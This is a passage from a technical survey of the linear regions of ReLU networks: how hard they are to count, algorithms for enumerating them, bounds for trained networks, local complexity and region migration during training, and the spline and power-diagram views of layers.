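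The proof uses the fact that counting the regions of an arbitrary hyperplane arrangement is #P-hard. It puts one ReLU neuron on each hyperplane, orients the neurons so that all of them are active at one chosen point, and adds up their outputs. No two regions of this network have the same gradient, so under all six definitions the count equals the number of regions in the arrangement. The hyperplane formula doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the exact number only for hyperplanes in general position. A layer with randomly drawn weights and biases almost surely meets that condition, so in one layer the difficulty comes from exact coincidences, such as many hyperplanes meeting along one line.

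Even deciding whether a network has more than one region can be hard. For activation regions it is easy, because a network has more than one whenever some first-layer neuron has a non-zero weight. For the four definitions that depend only on the function, it is also easy with one hidden layer, by grouping neurons that share a hyperplane and checking whether their kinks cancel. With two hidden layers, it becomes NP-hard under these four definitions, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.

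Exclusive-or shows how Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula into a network. It is true when "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" both hold. Let τ be a zigzag function that is 0 at 0 and 1 and negative everywhere else, which takes a few ReLUs to build. Their construction then gives

$$f(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \tau(x_1) + \tau(x_2) + \tfrac13 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)\bigr).$$

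The last two terms are penalties, one for each clause, and each equals 1 at the corners of the unit square where its clause fails. At (0, 1) and (1, 0) both penalties are zero and f = ⅓. At (0, 0) and (1, 1) one penalty makes the sum negative, and the τ terms do the same away from the corners. The function is zero except for two small peaks over the satisfying corners. If no assignment satisfied both clauses, f would be zero everywhere and the network would have a single region. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether a network has one region or several could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula is satisfiable. The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function, because one of them could be the constant zero.

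Estimating the number of regions can also be hard. For three or more hidden layers and n inputs, Stargalla and colleagues construct a network from a Boolean formula so that each satisfying assignment adds exactly $2^n$ regions. The network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $2^n + 1$ if it is satisfiable, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor smaller than $2^n + 1$ would show which is the case. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers, and the question is open for one. These approximation results apply to the function-based definitions of a region, not to activation regions.

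All of this concerns the worst case. A network that encodes a logic puzzle may not resemble one trained to recognise digits, and Stargalla and colleagues list faster counting for networks trained by gradient descent as an open direction. It is not even clear whether a finite algorithm can count convex regions, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space.

### Stepping from region to region

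One family of algorithms starts in a single region and explores outwards. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) describes the steps. The algorithm runs the network on an input and records the activation pattern, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. Many of these inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. To test one, the algorithm maximises its left-hand side subject to all the others. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If the maximum stays within the limit, the inequality is redundant. Each remaining inequality is a wall of the region, and flipping that neuron's bit gives the pattern on the other side. Repeating this for every new pattern eventually reaches every region.

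In the bottom band of the exclusive-or network, both neurons are off, so the inequalities are s ≤ 0 and s ≤ 1. The first implies the second, so only h₁ forms a wall, and flipping it leads to the middle band. Flipping h₂ would give the unreachable pattern (0, 1). Flipping one bit at a time also assumes that neurons switch separately. In the two-layer network of Stargalla and colleagues, four neurons switch at once along one boundary, and flipping any one of them alone does not lead to another region.

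*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), by Gaines and Bi, derives upper and lower bounds on the diameter of the graph that such an algorithm walks. Each region is a node in this graph, edges join neighbouring regions, and the diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one region to another.

Listing every region of a network takes roughly one linear program per neuron in each region. Woods and colleagues say the best known method, by Balestriero and LeCun, runs in time proportional to the number of regions, but they consider complete lists generally infeasible even for small networks. They also cite a parallel algorithm that can find every region of networks with thousands of neurons. Both can be true if the large networks have few inputs, because a layer of 60 neurons has at most 1,831 regions over two inputs but can have more than $10^{17}$ over 30.

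Woods and colleagues avoid listing every region. To explain why a controller did not choose some other action, they start at the current input's region and search outwards only until they find one where the network chooses that action.

### Counting with integer programming

Serra and colleagues encode the whole network as constraints for an optimisation solver. For each neuron they introduce a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and write the pre-activation as h − h̄, the difference of two non-negative numbers. For a sufficiently large constant M, the constraints h ≤ Mz and h̄ ≤ M(1 − z) force h̄ to be zero when z = 1 and h to be zero when z = 0, so h is the neuron's output in both cases. The solver then counts the combinations of zeros and ones that some input can produce.

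At an input exactly on a boundary, z could be either 0 or 1, so the solver might count a region that doesn't exist. Serra and colleagues therefore have the solver maximize the smallest output among the "on" neurons, and count only patterns where this maximum is positive.

They applied this to networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 22 hidden neurons in two layers and every pixel between 0 and 1. Even at this size, the median running time varied by a factor of about 450,000. The fastest networks had one neuron in the first layer, where the bound allows only 23 regions. The slowest had 19 in the first layer and three in the second. The solver has an advantage over stepping because it never needs to find neighbours, but it still has to find every pattern.

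### Exact pictures of a slice

Regions can be counted in much larger networks if the count is restricted to a plane. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) starts with a polygon in a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three training images. The first layer's boundaries cross the polygon as straight lines. The algorithm computes where the lines intersect, treats the intersections and segments as a graph, and finds the regions as the graph's smallest cycles. The second layer's boundaries are also straight inside each region, so the algorithm divides each region in the same way and continues layer by layer.

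Cutting a polygon with n lines produces at most on the order of n² regions, however many inputs the network has. For one randomly initialised layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, the program found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. A thousand lines in general position divide the whole plane into 500,501 regions, and the polygon holds about a quarter as many because the remaining crossings lie outside it. The program is much slower on deep networks, taking about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

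Activation regions are convex, so a plane meets each one in at most one piece, and the number of regions in the slice is a lower bound on the total. This bound can be very weak because a plane misses almost all regions when the input has thousands of dimensions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

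## How many regions trained networks have, and where they lie

The constructions in the previous section need carefully chosen weights. In practice, networks start from random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps. Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound on the average number of regions in a network with random weights. Let N be the number of hidden neurons and n the number of inputs, with N at least n. Then for any sufficiently large cube C in the input space,

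$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of activation regions that meet } C]}{\mathrm{vol}(C)} \;\le\; \frac{(TN)^n}{n!}.$$

The number of layers doesn't appear in the bound, whereas the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with it. T is a constant, and the theorem has four conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- Given the weights, the biases have a joint density too, so the other parameters never determine a bias exactly.
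- Gradients are moderate. For some number C_grad, the average of |∇z|ᵐ is at most C_gradᵐ for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1, where ∇z is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation.
- Biases are spread out. For some number C_bias, the joint density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, never exceeds C_biasᵏ.

T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. The theorem does not cover networks whose neurons share weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for them.

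The theorem does not require independent weights, so it also covers trained networks, whose weights are random because their initial weights were. But training could make C_grad and C_bias very large, and the bound would then be too loose to be useful. At the start of training, with the usual scale of random weights, C_grad depends only on the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. Networks where this sum is large are also numerically unstable, so C_grad is moderate in any network stable enough to begin training.

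### Why extra layers add so little

The argument is easiest with a single input. Regions are then intervals, and each interval ends where some neuron switches. Write a neuron's pre-activation as g(x) + b, where b is its bias. The neuron switches wherever the graph of g meets the horizontal line at height −b. If b has density ρ, the average number of crossings on an interval is

$$\int |g'(x)|\,\rho(-g(x))\,dx,$$

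which is at most C_bias times the total distance that g travels up and down. With average slopes of at most C_grad, N neurons therefore produce at most 1 + N·C_grad·C_bias·ℓ regions on average over an interval of length ℓ. A neuron in the tenth layer has the same limit as one in the first.

A network that repeatedly applies the triangle function T from the previous section avoids this limit because it has steep slopes and well-placed biases. After nine layers, its output has 512 pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, each with slope 512 or −512, and a neuron in the tenth layer with threshold ½ switches 512 times. With a threshold above 1, that neuron would never switch. With random weights at the usual scale, gradients have about the same typical size in every layer. A neuron could then switch many times only if its input oscillated within a small range and its bias happened to place the threshold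 inside that range.

With several inputs, the same limit applies along every line, so the number of regions per unit of volume grows at most like Nⁿ. Hanin and Rolnick also argue, without a full proof, that the average number of regions over the whole input space is about Nⁿ/n!, the same as for one layer of N neurons. This total doesn't depend on the constant T, which affects only how closely the regions are packed. For example, multiplying all biases by 10 stretches the arrangement of regions tenfold but leaves their number unchanged.

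"Few" is relative here, because the bound still allows the roughly 10⁹⁷⁵ regions of a single layer with 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs.

### Counts during training

To test whether training changes the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. On a plane the input dimension n is 2, so the predicted count for a network with N neurons is N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. With weights set by the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues, the same network would have more than two million regions.

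The counts started near N²/2, fell slightly, and then recovered, and no curve showed exponential growth. Each curve was an average over ten training runs with five planes per run.

MNIST is an easy task, so a network might not need more regions. To test tasks where more regions should help, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise, and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The predicted number of regions along a line through the input space is about 96, and the measured count rose only slightly as the share of random labels increased.

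Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks of the same shape for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The region count started near 96²/2 = 4,608 and rose more when there was more to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights changed the count by at most a small constant factor. The evidence for trained networks is experimental because they could not prove that C_grad and C_bias stay bounded during training.

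### What a network gains from more regions

Milkert and colleagues give a reason why training adds so few regions. If a neuron never switches between active and inactive across the data, a tiny change in its weights usually won't make it switch. The number of regions is therefore constant near most settings of the weights, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards a higher count. In one of their ordinary networks, the first two layers produced no breakpoints on the interval of interest.

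They instead use the parameterisation described in the previous section, which guarantees 2ᵈ regions for d layers, and then remove this constraint and continue with ordinary training. They compared the best of 30 such runs with the best of 30 ordinary runs, using networks with five layers of four neurons and 500 points from a smooth curve on [0, 1]. Their method's mean squared error was about 270 times lower for x³, 25 times lower for x¹¹, and more than 800 times lower for a sine and a hyperbolic tangent. With only ten training points, its error on unseen points was still 3 to 43 times lower.

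The number of regions probably explains only a small part of this. Five layers give 32 regions, but 20 neurons in a single layer can give 21. The squared error of the best fit with k linear pieces falls roughly as 1/k⁴, so going from 21 pieces to 32 would reduce it about fivefold. The ordinary networks must also have had fewer pieces than they could, or had them in worse places. About half of them failed completely, because every neuron in some layer was off for all inputs.

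Starting with many regions wasn't enough either. For x¹¹, networks that began with the special weights but skipped the constrained phase did little better than ordinary networks.

The advantage mostly disappeared in image classification. Milkert and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16 with copies of their network and retrained these layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The modified network was more accurate early in training, but both versions finished with similar accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. They suggest that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one answer to another.

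### Regions with few walls

Regions can also differ in shape, with up to one wall per neuron in the network. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) constructed networks that reach this limit, but showed that typical regions are much simpler.

With two inputs, regions have at most four sides on average, however deep the network is. Before any cuts, a large square is one region with four sides. When a new neuron's boundary cuts across a region, it splits the region in two and gives each part a new side. It also splits up to two of the old sides, where the cut ends. Each cut therefore adds one region and at most four sides to the total, so the average stays at or below four.

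Fan and colleagues prove that the regions of a network with n inputs and one hidden layer in general position have at most 2n + 1 walls on average once the layer has more than 2n² + n neurons. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the average region has about as many walls as a cube. They also state a bound of 3n − 1 for sufficiently wide deep networks without biases, but their proof treats every boundary as a flat hyperplane through the origin, which is true only in the first layer.

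Their largest experiment used a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. They started from 200 random noise images, moved in random directions from each, and found the first wall they hit. They stopped when 1,000 more attempts found no new wall. The average region had 1,677 walls out of a possible 26,796. This is close to 2 × 784 = 1,568, although the one-layer theorem doesn't cover LeNet-5. The method can miss small walls, and regions around noise may differ from regions around digits.

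Fan and colleagues call a region simple if it has fewer than half as many walls as the network has neurons, which is a loose standard. The LeNet-5 regions are simple by this standard, but such a region still has about 1,700 neighbouring regions.

### Measuring density around a point

Counting regions over a whole plane does not measure how closely they surround the data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) measures this with a quantity called local complexity. The method takes a small step of length r forwards and backwards from a point x along each of 25 random perpendicular directions, which gives 50 points around x. It runs all 50 through the first layer and counts the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others. It repeats this count in each later layer, using the 50 points as transformed by the layers before it.

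In the first layer, a neuron's boundary cuts the shape spanned by the 50 points exactly when it separates some of them from others, so the count is exact for that shape. In later layers the count is approximate because earlier layers bend the shape. For one convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion with r up to 0.014, and they used 0.005 in most experiments. The method counts nearby boundaries, not regions. On a small MNIST network, this count followed the same trend over training as exact region counts from SplineCam, which computes the regions on a plane.

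Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity more formally. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and compute how much boundary, on average, lies in a very small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. In the plane this is the length of boundary per unit of area. Averaging it over the data gives the network's local complexity. They show that it is approximately a sum over neurons,

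$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(x)\;\mathbf{1}_i(x)\,\big],$$

where ρᵢ(x) is the probability density with which the noise puts the boundary of neuron i exactly at x. The last factor is 1 if a path of neurons that are on connects neuron i to the output, and 0 otherwise.

In the exclusive-or network, both neurons have a gradient of length √2, and their boundaries are s = 0 and s = 1. With σ = 0.1, the density at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) is √2 × 3.99 ≈ 5.6, since each of these corners lies on one boundary and is far from the other. At (1, 1), where s = 2, the density is practically zero.

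### Boundaries move away from the data

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity around training images, test images and random points during training. It often fell at first, then rose, usually until the network classified every training image correctly, and later fell again. They call this late fall "region migration". In a four-layer MLP with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, it began after about 10,000 training steps.

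Local complexity fell around random points as well as around the data, so it was unclear where the region boundaries had gone. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the regions on planes through three training images and found that the region boundaries had gathered near the decision boundary. In one network, they compared four windows of equal area late in training. The two near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, roughly three to four times as many as the two away from it, which contained 33,273 and 32,018.

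Humayun and colleagues connect this movement to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. They looked for the same delay in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. A ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, began to improve on adversarial examples after about 10,000 training steps on the CIFAR10 image set. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy on them almost matched its accuracy on ordinary test images.

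In all their experiments with delayed generalisation or delayed robustness, the late fall in local complexity came before the improvement. Their explanation is that large regions around the training points make the network's function smoother there, so small changes to the input affect the output less.

Changing the training set-up shifted the timing:

| Change | Network and data | Late gain in robustness |
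|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, from 64 to 512 images | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Wider layers, from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| More correctly labelled images, from 1,000 to 60,000 | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| More randomly labelled images, from 1,000 to 60,000 | MLP, MNIST | Later |
| Stronger weight decay, from 0 to 1 | MLP, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and a smaller network, CIFAR10 | Absent or much later |

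This evidence shows that the late fall and the gain in robustness occur together, but not that the fall causes the gain. Humayun and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why boundaries first gather around the data and then leave, and they have no theory of the timing. The closest thing to a direct test is training with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activation using the average and spread over a batch of inputs and tends to move boundaries towards the data. With it, local complexity around the data was higher and the late gain in robustness did not appear, but batch normalisation also changes training in many other ways.

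The finding that region boundaries migrate during training may not extend to networks with batch normalisation. When Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on all of ImageNet, local complexity around test images kept rising and they saw no sign of migration. The exact pictures of boundaries moving come from small MNIST networks. For the CIFAR networks, the main evidence is the change in local complexity around individual points, and Humayun and colleagues ran most of these networks without batch normalisation, although it is standard in such networks.

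Some of the runs used GELU, which has no sharp switch and therefore no exact linear regions. The measure still works because it only checks whether a pre-activation changes sign. Local complexity behaved much as it did with ReLU in GELU MLPs trained on MNIST and in a transformer trained on modular addition, a standard test case for grokking. It also fell late in training in a 12-layer GPT-style model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, and the model became more robust to small changes in its token embeddings (the vectors that represent its input tokens). Local complexity there was highest near the training points early on, but after about 370,000 steps it was highest away from them, especially in the deeper layers.

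### Explanations for the late fall

Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall in local complexity, together with the gain in robustness, in a four-layer MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They then proved several bounds that connect local complexity to other properties of a network, including the rank of each layer's Jacobian, which is the number of independent input directions that still affect the layer. If this rank is low at every layer, local complexity has a low upper limit.

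Another bound involves the average size of the output's gradient over the data. Leaving aside two correction terms that are often small, it has the form

$$\text{average gradient size} \;\le\; \text{constant} \times \text{local complexity} \times \max_l C_l,$$

where $C_l$ is the most that the output can change per unit of change in layer l. A network with low local complexity therefore has small gradients around its data, as long as the $C_l$ stay moderate. Small gradients make adversarial examples harder to find with the usual attacks, which follow the gradient. But the $C_l$ can grow during training, and Patel and Montúfar saw local complexity and gradient size interact in more complicated ways in some runs.

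Patel and Montúfar also offer a possible cause of the late fall. Local complexity has an upper limit that depends on the size of the weights, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, lowers that limit. But to get a limit in terms of weight decay alone, they assume that a result for smooth networks carries over to ReLU networks. Weight decay also can't be the whole explanation, because Humayun and colleagues saw the late fall on CIFAR10 without it. Patel and Montúfar leave the full training dynamics as an open problem.

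De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, fit region migration into a more general account. They propose that a network first fits its training data quickly and then slowly discards details that it doesn't need. They describe three ways in which the second phase could reduce the number of regions, and the exclusive-or network can illustrate each one:

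- Boundaries can turn until they no longer cross among the inputs. The network's two boundaries are parallel, so they make three regions instead of four.
- A boundary can move out of the range of the inputs. If the inputs are limited to the unit square, s runs only from 0 to 2, so shifting h₂'s boundary from s = 1 to s = 2.1 leaves h₂ off everywhere and removes a region.
- Boundaries can merge. If h₂'s bias rose from −1 to 0, both neurons would switch on the line s = 0, leaving two regions.

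In their own experiments, they trained a small GELU transformer on division modulo 96 and on multiplying permutations, and estimated how much information its hidden layers retained about the input. The estimate began to fall at about the time training error reached zero. For division, that was after about 5,000 steps, but the network generalised only after about 100,000. The timing fits their account, but the experiments didn't measure the number of regions, so they don't show that it fell.

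Evidence on the total number of regions is mixed. A fall in local complexity around the data doesn't imply a fall in the total, because the boundaries may have moved elsewhere. Fan and colleagues saw the number of regions fall over 400 epochs in a network that predicted Covid-19 risk, but rise over 480 epochs on a plane through the input space of a small MNIST network. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions over 20 epochs of MNIST training, which is about 9,400 steps at their usual batch size, so their counts stop at about the point where Humayun and colleagues saw migration begin.

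## Each layer as a set of maximums: the max-affine spline account

Region counts measure how finely a network divides its input space, but not which affine map it applies in each region. *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes a layer in a way that captures both the regions and their maps. It starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron outputs the larger of two affine functions of its input, the constant zero and w·x + b.

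A max-affine spline does the same with any number of affine functions. With R of them it is

$$s(x) = \max_{r=1,\dots,R} \left(a_r \cdot x + \beta_r\right),$$

where the vectors $a_r$ are the slopes and the numbers $\beta_r$ are the offsets. For a single input t, max(0, t, 2t − 1) is a chain of three straight pieces that join at t = 0 and t = 1. Such a function is always convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint of a segment is never more than the average of its values at the two ends.

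Specifying a general piecewise-affine function requires a list of regions as well as a list of affine functions. A max-affine spline requires only the slopes and offsets, because region r is the set of inputs where function r is the largest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives this as the useful property of the convex case.

A layer has several outputs, so Balestriero and Baraniuk stack K max-affine splines, one per output, into a max-affine spline operator, or MASO:

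$$[z]_k = \max_{r=1,\dots,R} \left(A_{k,r} \cdot x + B_{k,r}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

With D inputs, A holds K × R × D slopes and B holds K × R offsets. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that every layer built from piecewise-affine, convex operations has this form. Here, a "layer" means one nonlinearity and any linear maps just before it.

| Layer | Pieces per output | Slopes | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
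| ReLU | 2 | 0, w | 0, b |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by η between 0 and 1 | 2 | ηw, w | ηb, b |
| Absolute value | 2 | −w, w | −b, b |
| Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of inputs | One per input in the group | A vector with a single 1, for each input in the group | 0 |
| Maxout, which outputs the largest of R learned affine functions | R | w₁, …, w_R | b₁, …, b_R |

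A ReLU layer that adds its input directly to its output, as some do, is still max-affine, because x_k + max(0, z_k) = max(x_k, x_k + z_k). A transformer's MLP block generally is not, because it multiplies the ReLU outputs by a second matrix before adding them to the residual stream, and negative entries in that matrix turn maximums into minimums. A ReLU with an upper limit is not max-affine either, since it is piecewise affine but not convex.

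ReLUs can in turn compute any max-affine spline. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) proves this with the identity max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v. A network can find the largest of m affine functions by keeping a running maximum and comparing it with one new function at a time. This takes m − 1 hidden layers of one neuron each, if every layer also receives the original input.

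### Choosing a piece, then applying it

The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network has two outputs, two pieces per output and two inputs. Its parameters are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -1\end{pmatrix},$$

where each row of A₁ and A₂ is the slope of one piece. With s = x₁ + x₂, this gives h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 1), as before.

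Evaluating a MASO takes two steps. The first finds which piece is largest at x for each output and records it as a one-hot code, a list of R entries with a 1 for the largest piece and 0 for the rest. The second applies the selected affine function for each output. For a ReLU neuron, the code is (1, 0) when the neuron is off and (0, 1) when it is on, so the second entries of all the codes form the activation pattern.

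The first step is a form of vector quantisation, a compression technique that assigns each vector to one of finitely many cells. A compression program would store only the cell's index, whereas a layer keeps the vector and uses the index to select an affine map. A soft version of the code, with fractions instead of zeros and ones, leads to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU.

In the exclusive-or network, the codes happen to group the four corners usefully. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a code, with h₁ on and h₂ off, and each of the other two corners has its own. A larger network rarely groups its data this way. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) checked how many images share a region of the whole network, using networks whose accuracy was near the best of the time. They found no two images in one region at any point in training. Images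 shared a region only in much smaller networks, and only in the regions made by the first few layers.

So the codes are more useful for measuring how far apart two inputs are than for sorting inputs into groups. Balestriero and Baraniuk developed a distance that compares signals by their codes. Inputs with different codes can still have the same output, though. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in the state of both neurons, yet the network outputs 0 for both.

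### Templates

Within a region the network computes Jx + c, so each output is the inner product of x with one row of J, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret the rows as templates that the network matches against its input. In an image classifier, each class has a template with as many entries as the image has pixels, and a class gets a high score when its template has a large inner product with the image. The templates depend on the input because J changes from region to region.

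The exclusive-or network has one output, so it has one template per band: (0, 0) at the bottom, (1, 1) in the middle and (−1, −1) at the top.

This interpretation led Balestriero and Baraniuk to add a penalty to the training objective that pushes the class templates towards being perpendicular. If two classes have similar templates, an image that matches one also scores well on the other. Suppose both templates have length 1 and their inner product is 0.8. An input equal to the first template scores 1 for its own class and 0.8 for the other, ignoring the constants, so a small disturbance could reverse their order. With perpendicular templates, the scores would be 1 and 0. Balestriero and Baraniuk report significantly better classification and less overfitting, with no change to the network's architecture.

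The gain shows that the penalty is useful, but it is weaker evidence that template matching describes the network well. Many penalties that restrict a network's weights reduce overfitting, and this one could help for the same reason. The word "template" also suggests a stored pattern that many images share, but in the networks that Balestriero and colleagues checked, no two images shared a region. A template is the gradient of one output at one input, which makes it a simple saliency map, a picture of which pixels most affect the output.

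Templates also determine how sharply a decision boundary bends. In a two-class classifier with one output, the boundary in each region is perpendicular to that region's template, so when it enters a neighbouring region it turns by the angle between the two templates. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the gradient but not these angles, so gradient size alone can't measure how bent a boundary is.

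Balestriero and colleagues apply this to a network with one hidden ReLU layer whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, and conclude that the decision boundary bends more where fewer neurons are on. For example, if all neurons contribute equally strongly to the output, the template turns by 45 degrees when a neuron switches on with only one other on, and by about 6 degrees with 100 others on.

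### Regions as cells with centres

Balestriero and colleagues also show that a layer's regions form a power diagram, which generalizes the Voronoi diagram. A Voronoi diagram assigns every location to the nearest of a set of points called centres. A power diagram compares squared distances after subtracting a constant for each centre, so raising a centre's constant enlarges its cell at the expense of the others.

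For a ReLU layer the derivation is short. Let $q_k$ be 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The neuron's output is the larger of 0 and $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, so its state is the choice of $q_k$ that makes $q_k(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$ largest. Each neuron's choice is independent of the others, so the pattern of the whole layer is the one that maximises the sum

$$\sum_k q_k (w_k \cdot x + b_k) = \mu_q \cdot x + \sum_k q_k b_k, \qquad \mu_q = \sum_k q_k w_k.$$

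Now expand the squared distance from x to $\mu_q$:

$$|x - \mu_q|^2 = |x|^2 - 2\,\mu_q \cdot x + |\mu_q|^2.$$

The term $|x|^2$ is the same for every pattern, so maximising the sum is the same as minimising

$$|x - \mu_q|^2 - \mathrm{rad}_q, \qquad \mathrm{rad}_q = |\mu_q|^2 + 2\sum_k q_k b_k.$$

The layer's regions are therefore the cells of a power diagram. The centre of a region is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on in that region, and its constant follows from the same weights and the biases. For other MASO layers, the centre and constant come from the summed slopes and offsets of the pieces that are largest in the region. Balestriero and colleagues call the centre a centroid and the constant a radius, though a positive constant is really the square of a radius. For any x outside the circle of that radius around the centre, the quantity being minimised is the squared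 length of the tangent from x to the circle.

The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network gives these cells:

| Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Centre | Constant | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | s ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 < s ≤ 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 2) | 6 | s > 1 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | empty |

The input (½, 0) is in the middle band. Its squared distances to the centres (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are 0.25, 1.25 and 6.25, so the nearest centre is (0, 0). Subtracting the constants gives 0.25, −0.75 and 0.25, so the middle band's centre, (1, 1), has the lowest value. In the table, the missing pattern has the same centre as the middle band but a smaller constant, so no input can belong to it.

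The middle band's centre, (1, 1), lies in the top band. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the constants can place a centre outside its own region. A centre therefore need not be a typical member of its region.

For h₂ alone, both constants are zero because its bias, −1, is minus half the squared length of its weight vector, (1, 1). The neuron is off for inputs nearer to (0, 0) and on for inputs nearer to (1, 1). A whole layer's regions form an ordinary Voronoi diagram if each neuron's bias is minus half the squared length of its weight vector and the weight vectors are perpendicular to each other.

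The weights also control the shapes of the cells. If each weight vector has a single non-zero entry, all boundaries are parallel to the coordinate axes. If the weight matrix has rank one, as in the exclusive-or network, the cells are parallel bands and their centres lie on one line through the origin.

A power diagram with $2^K$ unrelated centres would be impractical to store or search. A ReLU layer generates all its centres and constants from K weight vectors and K biases, and it finds the cell containing x by checking K signs. By the formula of Balestriero and colleagues, this takes about eight million operations for a layer with 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, while comparing x with every possible centre would take more than $2^{4000}$. The number of operations the layer needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible cells.

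The saving comes with the restriction that training cannot, in general, adjust one region and leave the others as they were. Changing one neuron's weights moves the centre of every pattern in which that neuron is on, which is half of all patterns. Montúfar and colleagues found a similar rigidity in the affine maps of deep networks.

Different centres can describe the same regions. If we double the weights and bias of h₁ and halve its output weight, its boundary, all the regions and the network's function stay the same, but the middle band's centre moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the top band's from (2, 2) to (3, 3). To interpret a centre's position, we first have to choose a scale for each neuron.

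### Power diagrams through depth

The second layer divides its own input space, the space of first-layer outputs, into a power diagram. To see what this does to the network's inputs, take one region of the first layer, where the layer computes Jx + c. Let W and b be the second layer's weights and biases and q one of its patterns, written as a column vector. Substituting Jx + c into the sum from the previous derivation gives another power diagram, with

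$$\mu = J^\top W^\top q, \qquad \mathrm{rad} = |\mu|^2 + 2\,(W^\top q)\cdot c + 2\, q \cdot b.$$

Only the part of this diagram inside the first-layer region applies, and each first-layer region has its own J and c and so its own diagram. Later layers divide the pieces in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues call the result a power diagram subdivision. (Their formula for deep networks gives the constant the opposite sign and adds it to the distance, which amounts to the same thing.)

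An earlier section added a second-layer neuron with pre-activation h₁ − 2h₂ − ½ to the exclusive-or network. Its centre for "off" is always (0, 0), with constant 0. Its centre for "on" changes from band to band. In the middle band it is (1, 1) with constant 1, which puts the boundary at s = ½. In the top band it is (−1, −1) with constant 5, which puts the boundary at s = 3/2. The centre for the strip between s = 1 and s = 3/2 therefore lies at s = −2, well outside the strip.

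Balestriero and colleagues found that, in a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, the centre of the region around an image moves further from that region with depth.

For a given input and layer, the centre is the gradient of the sum of that layer's outputs with respect to the input, so ordinary gradient code can compute both it and the affine map. The constant, too, depends only on the affine map at that input. Power diagrams also describe parts of the unembedding (the final step from the residual stream to token scores) and of attention in transformers.

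Balestriero and colleagues also measured the distance from each data point to the nearest region boundary. Training changed these distances only slightly, leaving a few more points close to a boundary. This may be the early phase that Humayun and colleagues later described, in which boundaries gather around the data before moving away. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that training mostly works by shaping the regions. They also thought that deeper layers subdivide only some regions, probably those with images that are hard to classify.

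### What the composition loses

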